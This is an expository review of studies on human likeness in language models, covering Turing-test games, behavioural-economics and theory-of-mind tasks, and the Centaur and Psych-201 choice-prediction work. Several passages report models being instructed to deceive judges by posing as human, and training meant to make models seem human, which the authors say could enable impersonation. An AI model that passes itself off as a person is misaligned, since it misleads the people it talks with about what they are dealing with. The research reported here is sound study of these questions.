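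Hasan and colleagues had various models write 12,600 conversations between a patient and a doctor. They paired conversations with clearly different scores and trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. In a blind comparison, 69 people played the doctor, chatted with two programs side by side and rated which seemed more human. With ties counted as half a point, the trained version of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 62%, the untrained version 54% and GPT-4o-mini 34%. Nobody compared these programs with a real patient, so the result shows that training made the model seem more human, but not that it could pass as a person.

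The gain was modest, but it came from training on style. Larger models did not clearly gain more than smaller ones. On three measures of emotional intelligence, the 14B model's results hardly changed (0.38 to 0.40, 0.66 to 0.67 and, on a 100-point scale, 54.7 to 52.3). Some of the smaller models improved on these tests, but the 14B model's results suggest that a developer can make a model seem more human without making it much better at understanding emotions.

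If seeming human is a separate skill, it is weak evidence of a system's other abilities. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability whether it won 36% of its games or 73%. A dull, wordy assistant may be just as capable as one that types "idk". Sounding human is also weaker evidence of a human-like mind, because developers can train a system to do it directly. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method for deception or impersonation, and that the researchers have no direct way to prevent this.

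### Longer games and better judges

Jones and Bergen's judges were mostly laypeople making quick decisions, so the test may have been too easy to pass. Jones and Bergen accept some of this criticism and have answered other parts with new data.

Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific to find out whether five minutes was too short. The conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The extra time did not let judges identify the language models. GPT-5's score is lower than GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific participants, but we can't tell whether the longer chats or the different model caused this. Jones and Bergen grant that games lasting an hour or more might be harder for the models. The Finnish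 games took 30 to 100 minutes, but the players were judging and answering at the same time, and each judge asked only about five questions.

The inexperience of the judges is a more serious problem. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who judged well. But they compared laypeople with other laypeople, and left testing experts in AI or psychology to future work. Their judges also got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. *The diligent Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that what people can tell apart depends on their knowledge and tools. It cites Cicero's example of a chicken farmer who could distinguish eggs that look identical to everyone else.

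The HAL results partly support this argument, since the score detected differences in the transcripts that the judges had missed. But the 557 games included ELIZA and the models without a persona, so the 77% may not apply to GPT-4.5 with a persona.

People who know a subject or a person well can also be better judges. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues of one of the researchers tried to distinguish that researcher from a system that drew on ten years of the researcher's messages. They chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not significantly different from chance, but with so few rounds the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.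 The game also gave each round a fixed topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to discourage the personal questions a suspicious friend would ask, such as what the judge gave the person for their last birthday.

Stronger incentives might also make a difference, and Jones and Bergen suggest offering them in future tests because the course credit and pay gave participants little reason to try hard. *Does the adversarial Turing test exist*, a proposal on LessWrong, would include some all-human panels to measure how often judges report an AI when none is present. This rate could be quite high, since readers in Rathi and colleagues' study mistook 27% of real people for AI.

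The models were also told to deceive. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Some critics think this is unfair to the machine, which has to lie while the person only has to be honest. Jones and Bergen mention a version in which the man and the machine both pretend to be women, so that both have to deceive, and they think this would probably be harder for the judge. Because of the instruction, the 73% describes what GPT-4.5 could do when told to pass as a person. An ordinary assistant that says it is an AI when asked would lose almost every game.

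Text-only tests also leave out the sound of a voice. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, human judges were right about 73% of the time. The figure isn't directly comparable with Jones and Bergen's because the test was designed differently, but it suggests that judges may still be able to identify machines by voice.

### From single conversations to patterns

These experiments are good evidence for likeness of output, because they show that a suitably instructed model can write messages that ordinary people accept as a person's over five or fifteen minutes. The experiments are much weaker evidence for likeness of pattern, because each judge sees only one short conversation with a given program.

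In another paper titled *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected game theory problems from professors and from GPT-5 and put them all in the same format. They asked 67 students who had taken game theory to say who had written each problem. The students were right 50.9% of the time, almost exactly chance. Yet in aggregate, GPT-5's problems differed from the professors'.

The same could easily be true of conversation. If GPT-4.5 played its character with a thousand judges, any one of the chats might pass as human, but all of them would be with much the same introverted young person. A thousand real participants would include retired teachers, people who hate slang and people who talk a lot about their dogs.

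A shy student might send short replies because talking to strangers makes them uncomfortable, but GPT-4.5 sent short replies after Jones and Bergen told it to play someone shy. The judges could not see that instruction.

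## Psychology experiments: whether models show typical human tendencies

Over decades, psychologists have collected tasks on which people predictably make mistakes or depart from economic theory. Researchers can give a language model the same task a hundred times and compare its answers with those of the people in the original experiment. This is a more direct way than an imitation game to test whether a model's answers follow human patterns.

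### Gambles and probabilities

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen classic questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions concern preferences, such as whether to take a gamble, and ten concern beliefs, mostly about probability. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational by the standards of economic theory but matched the most common answer in earlier experiments with people.

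One question from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky has two parts. In the first, you have just received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both cases, you end up with $1,500 if you take the certain option, or have an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000 if you gamble. Yet most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second, apparently because they think of the second case as a loss.

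GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this inconsistent, human-like pair of answers in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the certain option both times in all 100 runs. The table shows the four models' overall results.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
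| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The four models mostly shared people's inconsistent preferences but not their mistakes about probability. Compared with older models from the same companies, they gave more human-like answers about preferences and more correct answers about beliefs. A typical person shows both kinds of bias, so Gemini 1.5 Pro, which showed five human-like preferences and no errors of belief, doesn't much resemble a typical person. Bini and colleagues guess that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them find the right statistical answers, but they did not test this.

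They also showed six of the models graphs of a randomly varying quantity and asked for forecasts. People tend to expect an unusually high or low value to last longer than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake. The larger ones forecast the next value well but made the mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. A more detailed description of the random process made the larger models' forecasts more biased, although the same information had made no difference to people. So a model can share a human bias but respond differently from people when the task changes.

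### Simulated friendships

The Bulgarian broadcaster BNT reported that AI is behaving more and more like a human, because models in virtual social networks choose "friends" as people do. The report doesn't name a paper, but its description closely matches an experiment in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024).

Sociologists have found that people often connect with those who are already popular, with friends of their friends, and with people like themselves. Papachristou and Yuan tested whether a model does the same. They had it play each member of a network in a separate conversation and told it to choose friends from a list of profiles.

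The models tended to link to popular members of a network, to friends of friends and to members similar to themselves. To test for popularity, researchers added 200 members one at a time and showed each newcomer who was already connected to whom. For friends of friends, they split 50 members into two groups, with many links inside each group and few between them, and asked each member to add a link. For similarity, they gave each of 50 members a random hobby, favourite colour and home location, and let each make up to five links.

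Some newer models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, tended to choose the most connected member, which produced star-shaped networks with almost everyone attached to the same person. Human networks also have popular members, but few groups of friends are this centralised.

Papachristou and Yuan also used real networks, including Facebook friendships at American universities. They removed one of a person's friends, then asked the model to choose from 15 candidates, one of whom was the missing friend. They summarised the choices with a formula in which the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to

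(popularity)^a × (similarity)^b × (shared friends)^c

The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* measure how strongly each feature affects the model's choice. At the California Institute of Technology, the exponent for similarity was 1.95 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If one candidate's similarity score is twice another's and everything else is equal, GPT-4 is about 3.9 times as likely to choose that candidate (2^1.95) and Claude about 1.5 times, so they can't both match the students. The main results list exponents for models but not for people, so they support the claim that models' preferences run in the same direction as people's, but not that they are equally strong.

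### Reasoning about other minds

Many tests of whether models understand what people think use short stories. In a well-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the participant has to say where Sally will look for it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) cites a finding that GPT-3.5 got 93% of such false-belief tasks right, about as many as a nine-year-old. It also describes later experiments in which models that could predict a character's behaviour from a story often failed to adapt to a partner.

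In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which the player has to act on a judgement about an opponent. Mentalization means inferring other people's beliefs and intentions and using them to guide one's own choices. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't, so the employee benefits from predicting what the employer will do.

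Sixty-seven people each played 150 rounds as the employee. Most model setups played the same game about 50 times, and GPT-5 played it 100 times. The employer was a computer program that estimated how likely the employee was to work. After each round it moved the estimate 30% of the way towards what the employee had just done, so one round of work would raise the estimate from 50% to 65%. The program also accounted for how its own choices affected what the employee expected.

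Some models played under two conditions. In one, they simply chose. In the other, they first had to predict what the employer would do.

| Player | Rounds worked | Rounds in which the choice changed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5, choice only | 34% | 53% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1, choice only | 5% | 4% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, prediction first | 47% | 70% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek, choice only | 1% | 0.4% | 0.36 |
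| DeepSeek, prediction first | 40% | 39% | 0.50 |

Asking for a prediction greatly improved the results, and Sohail and colleagues conclude that it made the models reason better about their opponent. This is plausible for GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse, yet both models earned more than before. They may have earned more simply because they stopped making the same choice in nearly every round. Across all the groups, including people, those who switched more often tended to earn more.

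Sohail and colleagues then compared three formulas for how a player might choose. In the first, the player learns only from past payoffs. In the second, the player tracks the opponent's habits, and in the third, the player also considers how their own moves will influence the opponent. The third formula was the best fit for people and for GPT-5, and also for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when those two models made predictions first.

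The best-fitting formula can still fit badly. For DeepSeek without predictions, players simulated with that formula worked in 66% of rounds, while the real DeepSeek worked in about 1%. For GPT-5, the simulated players nearly matched the real working rate and payoff, but they switched in 43% of rounds instead of 53%. These fits are modest evidence that the models' decision process resembles that of humans, because they depend entirely on the choices and on which formulas the researchers tried.

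The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every depth, and it did better as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level performance, which means succeeding as often as people, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors. GPT-5 was above human level in this game, which made it less human-like. The formula that best described people's play also best described DeepSeek's, but not GPT-5's, even though DeepSeek scored lower than people.

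### Human-looking results from other causes

A model may give the typical human answer because the question was in its training data. Many textbooks include Kahneman and Tversky's problems, usually with both the answer most people give and the answer theory recommends, so a model could have learned either. Bini and colleagues kept the wording close to the original, so this contamination could explain some of their results.

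The usual control is to write a new version of a familiar test that looks similar but has a different answer. In a common false-belief story, a woman finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate". The bag is full of popcorn, but she can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 answered such stories correctly. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. It had probably followed the pattern of the familiar story without working out what she could see. GPT-3.5 is very old, so its failure is poor evidence about current models, but the same control works for them.

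The wording of a test can also give away the answer. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao reported in 2019 that BERT, an earlier language model, had scored up to 77% on a test of understanding arguments, close to the score of untrained people. The word "not" appeared more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones. When Niven and Kao added altered questions so that such words appeared equally often in both, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a similar problem with images, in which a system for recognising skin cancer had learned to use a ruler in the photograph as a clue.

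Sohail and colleagues took such a precaution by renaming "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as J, Q and Z for the models, because models favour some of those words over others.

Papachristou and Yuan tested whether their models would match people on any feature in the profiles, however trivial. They added a random lucky number from 0 to 9 and found that models matched on it less strongly than on hobbies, as we would expect of people. However, there were ten lucky numbers and only three hobbies, so few candidates had the same lucky number. Their measure of matching runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. By a rough calculation, a program that picked the five candidates with the most features in common, without knowing what any feature meant, would score about 0.6 for hobbies and only 0.3 for lucky numbers. A fairer control would use three lucky numbers. The models also matched on favourite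 colour about as strongly as on hobbies, as a feature-counting program would. Papachristou and Yuan note that people, too, can favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

The experimenter chooses the prompt, and different prompts can produce quite different behaviour. In the test of friends of friends, the profiles mainly listed the friends that the model and each candidate had in common, so the model had little else on which to base its choice. In the popularity test, the resulting networks differed when the profiles gave only each person's number of links.

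Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think like a rational investor made their answers slightly more rational. For three questions about gambles, the researchers then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29%, and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Bini and colleagues suggest that the models were given too much information. The summary may also have made the usual human answers more likely by describing them.

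If a human-like tendency appears under only one prompt, the prompt may be responsible. For example, Sohail and colleagues instructed models to predict the opponent, which is part of the strategy they were testing for. To guard against this, researchers can choose several reasonable prompts in advance and report the results for all of them.

### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies to machines a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous for language. Competence is what someone can do or knows how to do, and performance is what they actually do on a particular occasion. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* points out that someone who can't read a page because their view is blocked may still know how to read. Similarly, when a machine does worse than a person, it may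 lack the ability, or something about the test may have kept it from using that ability.

Ying and colleagues cite work by Andrew Lampinen that shows how unequal test conditions can mislead. An earlier comparison had found that people handled sentences with nested clauses, such as "The actor that the mothers near the student watch is tired", better than language models did. But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with some examples, it did better than the people had. It would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier result that models can't process such sentences.

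The same reasoning applies when the model wins. In Sohail and colleagues' games, each model saw a record of the previous ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5's advantage at rock-paper-scissors could therefore come partly from better memory or more time, and less from understanding opponents better. The researchers acknowledge the difference in memory and say that showing people the same record would strengthen their claims.

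A fair comparison gives people and models the same instructions, practice and constraints. If the model gets three worked examples, people should get them too. If people have to rely on memory, researchers can limit what the model sees. When researchers alter a familiar question to test for contamination, people should also get the altered version, because some of them may answer from habit too.

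Giving people and models the same test doesn't always make the comparison fair. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. Eight hundred questions in one sitting might be a fair test for a model, but a person's answers would mostly reflect boredom. Researchers could instead divide the questions among several people.

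The tests also have to be marked fairly. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine popular AI tests and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test that asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." People rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the official answer is "unsupportive", so a model that answered as most people do would have lost a mark.

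*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. Someone who says that a model doesn't really understand other minds because it fails a test based on a difficult story should first check how many people pass.

Defenders of AI may blame every failure on the test. The distinction between performance and competence is most useful when it leads to a prediction. If someone thinks unclear instructions caused a failure, they can clarify the instructions and see whether the model improves, as Lampinen did. If it still fails after several such changes, a lack of competence becomes the better explanation.

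### The same average with a different spread

Even a fair test can mislead if researchers compare only the typical answers. In Kahneman and Tversky's original data, 84% of people took the certain gain and 69% gambled on the loss. Three of the models in Bini and colleagues' experiment gave both majority answers in every run, so they matched the typical person but did not reproduce the variation among people.

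Suppose an insurance company uses one of these models to predict how 1,000 customers would choose. The model would predict that all 1,000 take the certain option for the gain and that all 1,000 gamble for the loss, when the real numbers would be about 840 and 690. Between 53% (84 + 69 − 100) and 69% of people must give both majority answers, so between 310 and 470 of the customers would choose differently from the model on at least one question.

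A model can match the average human response without responding as any person did. If half of a group gives $10 to charity and the other half gives nothing, a model that always gives $5 matches the group's average, even though nobody gave $5.

Part of this uniformity comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Bini and colleagues used a moderate value in their main experiments. Sohail and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the answers vary as little as possible, for every model except GPT-5. A higher temperature would produce more variety and might give the right percentages, but repeated runs of one model would still differ only by chance. A cautious person, by contrast, will probably still be cautious next week. To imitate a population, a model would need to represent consistent differences between people.

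Researchers often try to add such differences by telling a model whom to imitate. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to complete a questionnaire about moral values as people from 19 cultures, with 50 runs for each. People's real answers differed between cultures, especially about authority and loyalty, but Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied much less. The assigned culture made no significant difference to Mistral 7B's answers on 34 of the 36 questions, but it did affect Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on all but two. Qwen's answers were also the closest to people's on average, though they were still about 0.8 points away on a five-point scale.

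A stricter test is whether a model can predict what one particular person will choose. Research with the Centaur model and the Psych-201 dataset aims to do this.

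## Predicting people's choices one by one

Psychologists often keep a full record of a participant's session, including the instructions, every question and every key the participant pressed. Researchers can give a language model this record up to the first answer and note the probability it assigns to each key. Then they add the key the participant pressed and repeat the process for each later answer. The model has to predict one person's choices in order, including mistakes, so predicting the most common answer each time is not enough.

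### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For each choice, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to what the person actually did. They take its natural logarithm, average over all *T* choices and reverse the sign:

NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

A choice that the model gave a probability of 100% adds 0 to the total before averaging. A choice given 50% adds 0.69, and one given 1% adds 4.61. Lower scores are better, and confident wrong predictions make the score much worse.

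Suppose a question has two possible answers and 30% of people get it wrong. One model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, and another gives it 70%.

First model: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61 ≈ 1.39

Second model: 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 ≈ 0.61

The first model is better at getting the right answer but much worse at predicting people's choices, so by this measure it is less human-like. Its predictions are even worse than a coin toss, which would score 0.69.

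The second model's 0.61 is the best possible score only for a model that makes the same predictions for everyone. If the same three people in ten get every question of this kind wrong, a model could use someone's first few answers to identify their group, and its score would fall towards zero. A model therefore scores better if its predictions reflect consistent differences between people.

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare. Pure guessing scores 1.10 when there are three options instead of two, so a score of 0.9 would be fairly good with three options but bad with two.

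### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) presented a model called Centaur, the best-known attempt to do well on this measure. The researchers wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text. This collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, many of them made in tasks about learning which option gives the best reward.

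The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, which means they trained the finished model further on this narrower set of records. They left Llama's original numbers unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original total, which they adjusted to improve the predictions. They trained Centaur only to predict the participants' responses, not to write the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

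For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and held out the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists have written for particular kinds of task. Then they tried experiments outside the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships looking for treasure with a story about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task that had two, and another used logical reasoning questions based on an American law school entrance test.

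| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every choice people actually made a probability of about 64%, and 0.58 if it gave each about 56%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had a cognitive model to compare. Its uncertainty also tracked how long people took to respond, although nobody had trained it on response times.

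The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, while Binz and colleagues fitted one set of values to everybody. In the task with a third option, the cognitive model also used values from the two-option version, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than guessing. So comparing Centaur with Llama is probably more informative than comparing it with the cognitive models.

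### Predicting without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to be told what the task is. They used the four tasks on which it had best matched people. In one, the garden task, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in two gardens. A typical line of the record gives a tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed to accept or reject it, and the points that followed.

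Liu and Ding altered what Centaur received in three ways and compared its scores with those of the cognitive models.

| Condition | What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction free | The record of the session without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | The record, with an order to output J every time | 4 of 4 |
| Context free | Only the sequence of keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

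In the first two conditions, Centaur also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur uses statistical cues in the data, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The context-free result is the most damaging. A list of keys contains no information about trees or gardens, yet on two tasks it was enough to predict choices better than a formula designed for the purpose. Repeated choices could explain this. If someone presses the same key as last time on 90% of trials, a rule that assigns a 90% probability to a repeat scores 0.33 without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu had already found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that much of Centaur's advantage came from such links between successive choices, and that it did worse than cognitive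 models on some tasks once they removed the history of choices.

The other two conditions show less. Without the instructions, the record still shows which tree came up, what the participant did and what would have happened otherwise, and a reader could work out most of the game from that. The misleading instruction was to output J whatever came before or after, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes it as an order to choose option A. Liu and Ding reason that a model that understood this instruction would always answer J. But Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant does, not to obey orders. If a record begins with "always press J" and then shows someone pressing I about half the time, a sensible observer would conclude that this person is ignoring the order and expect them to keep doing so.

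Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition on all four tasks, so it does use the context. People also tend to repeat their earlier choices, and a good predictor should pick that up. The critique mainly weakens what we can infer from Centaur's wins over cognitive models. Some of those wins may come from habits that the cognitive models leave out, and have little to do with how people solve the task.

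Liu and Ding suspect overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly elsewhere. The results on new participants can't rule this out, because those participants did the same experiments and their data could share the same quirks. The results on new tasks are better evidence against overfitting, and according to Live Science, Liu and Ding did not address them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told the site that the critique does "shift the burden of proof" but does not refute the wider programme. The Centaur team had not replied to the site's questions by publication.

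### Running Centaur on its own

In all these tests, Centaur sees what the person did on every earlier trial. Producing a whole session alone is harder, with each choice depending on the model's own previous choices. For example, the rule "same again, 90% of the time" works well for predicting someone who usually repeats their last choice. But if it were used to generate a whole session, it would keep pressing one key and occasionally switch at random, whatever the rewards were.

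Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in three experiments. In the horizon task, people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, and they explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it seemed to explore about as much as they did.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on the same task, with much less favourable results. The number of choices remaining did not affect its behaviour the way it affects people's, and its share of good choices did not rise over time as theirs does. Both teams could be right, because they used different measures and a model can earn about as much as people on average even if its trial-by-trial choices differ from theirs.

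They also tried a task in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped after 50 trials. In some runs Centaur never switched. The original Llama, which was worse at predicting single choices, adapted better. The comparison data came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so this is better evidence that Centaur failed to adapt than that it differs from humans. But on a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made far more errors than human participants, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the current one.

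For some purposes this matters more than the NLL. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using models like Centaur to generate data for new experiments before recruiting participants, and describes this data as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. A researcher who used Centaur to plan a study of how people adapt to change could be badly misled by the runs that never switched. The paper does call for continual checks against human data.

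### Assistants predict people less well

Most researchers who use AI in place of human participants use ordinary assistants rather than unusual models like Centaur. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training that produces an assistant makes a model better or worse at predicting people's choices. Many of the same researchers worked on the Centaur paper. Their new dataset, Psych-201, has 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses, and covers more countries and age groups than Psych-101.

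In one experiment's record, a participant judged whether compound words exist in English. They correctly rejected "bunkpunk" and "westscheme" and accepted "bloodshed", but also rejected "seaplane". A model with accurate information about English words will give that last answer a low probability unless it accounts for people sometimes failing to recognize an ordinary word.

The researchers compared how well the predictions of base models and their post-trained versions matched people's responses, using three model families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They call this match behavioural alignment, which is separate from whether a model shares human values. The base model did better in almost every comparison. On average, behavioural alignment was lower than the base model's by 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

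These figures are effect sizes called Cohen's *d*. Each is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores typically vary. For example, if the standard deviation of men's heights is 7 centimetres, an effect of 0.11 is a difference of about 8 millimetres, and 0.14 is about one centimetre. Researchers commonly call even 0.2 small. If the NLL scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked score from an instruction-trained model would be worse than one from its base model about 53% of the time.

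So post-training does not make a model's predictions very different from people's behaviour, but the effect still matters because it appears so consistently. It is also not tiny by the standards of this research. Centaur's lead over Llama with new participants, a result published in *Nature*, was an effect of 0.20.

The loss was larger in newer Qwen models:

| Generation | Average loss from instruction training |
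|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Meanwhile, the base models got better at predicting people, so a growing gap between them and the assistants doesn't have to mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did. And the trend comes from one company's models.

### Why the match gets worse

Overconfidence is a plausible cause. People are inconsistent, but post-training may push a model towards almost always giving the same answer to a question, like the model in the worked example that gave the right answer 99% of the time.

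Binz and colleagues tested this by looking at accuracy, meaning how often the model's most likely answer matched the person's. In the worked example, both models have the same most likely answer, so both predict people correctly 70% of the time despite their very different NLLs. If post-training only made models more confident, accuracy should stay the same. It fell, so at least some of the post-trained models' most likely answers must have changed. Overconfidence therefore can't be the only cause, but it could still account for much of the loss. Adjusting each model's confidence to fit the data and then measuring the remaining gap would give a better idea of how much.

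The format of the test is another possible cause. A record of an experiment reads like the documents a base model continues, whereas an assistant has been trained for conversation. The researchers tried presenting the records in the assistants' usual chat format, and the scores got worse, so the lack of that format does not explain the result. But an assistant might still do better if asked outright to predict what a fallible participant would press.

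The researchers attribute this to the different goals of the two kinds of training. Human text is full of shortcuts and biases, and a base model learns to reproduce them. Training for correct reasoning then replaces them with correct answers. This explanation fits the finding that the losses were largest in experiments on reasoning and on language, and Bini and colleagues' observation that newer models make fewer of the usual human mistakes about probability.

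The paper's title is a little too broad, though, because Centaur is also a post-trained model. On tasks that were in neither its training data nor Psych-101, it predicted people better than its base model did, by an average effect of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Training on what people chose seems to improve the match, while training a model to be helpful and correct reduces it.

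A model can get better at chatting like a person while getting worse at predicting what a person will choose, because these are different kinds of human likeness. So the result doesn't mean that assistants sound less human. GPT-4.5 was post-trained, and with the right persona it convinced most of Jones and Bergen's judges that it was human.

All the models in the study were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not generally release their base models, so outsiders can't make the same before-and-after comparison. Those companies also train differently, so the loss could be larger or smaller in their models.

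### Personal details

Binz and colleagues also tested telling a model whom to imitate, as Münker did with cultures. They put a short interview before each record, giving details such as age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers. This made almost no difference, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. The interviews helped no more in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

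*Toward an automated science of the mind* also includes the idea of simulating a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task, and this result counts against it. Personal details may still be relevant to how people choose. By the fiftieth trial the model has been given 49 of the person's choices, which are probably a better guide to how cautious she is than her age and nationality. Details might help more at the start of a session, or when a model has no earlier choices to use.

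Describing a person to a model can change its answers without improving its predictions. Telling a model that it is a retired Bulgarian teacher may well make it sound like one. The Psych-201 test measures whether the description brings its answers closer to what that particular teacher did.

### Prediction and explanation

Someone who has watched a neighbour leave the house at 7:40 every weekday can accurately predict when he will leave tomorrow without knowing why he leaves then. Knowing the reason helps when circumstances change, because someone who knows that he catches the 7:52 train can also predict what he will do during a rail strike.

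*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this complaint about Centaur, arguing that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. It also argues that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers alter an experiment or give it absurd instructions, because nothing in it corresponds to the basic limits of the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. For example, Centaur has a record of earlier trials, like the models in Sohail and colleagues' games, while participants must remember them.

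A predictor can be useful without explaining what it predicts. Namazova and colleagues compare the ideal simulated participant to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. They object that Centaur's simulated behaviour isn't reliable enough yet, which is a separate question from whether Centaur works like a mind.

The *Nature* paper also shows how a predictor can help people find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differed in reliability, liked them. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of how people decided. According to that description, participants counted the favourable ratings and followed the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

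This rule fitted the choices better than the three the original experimenters had considered, but much less well than Centaur did. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a better expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend:

value = s × (ratings weighted by expert) + (1 − s) × (number of favourable ratings)

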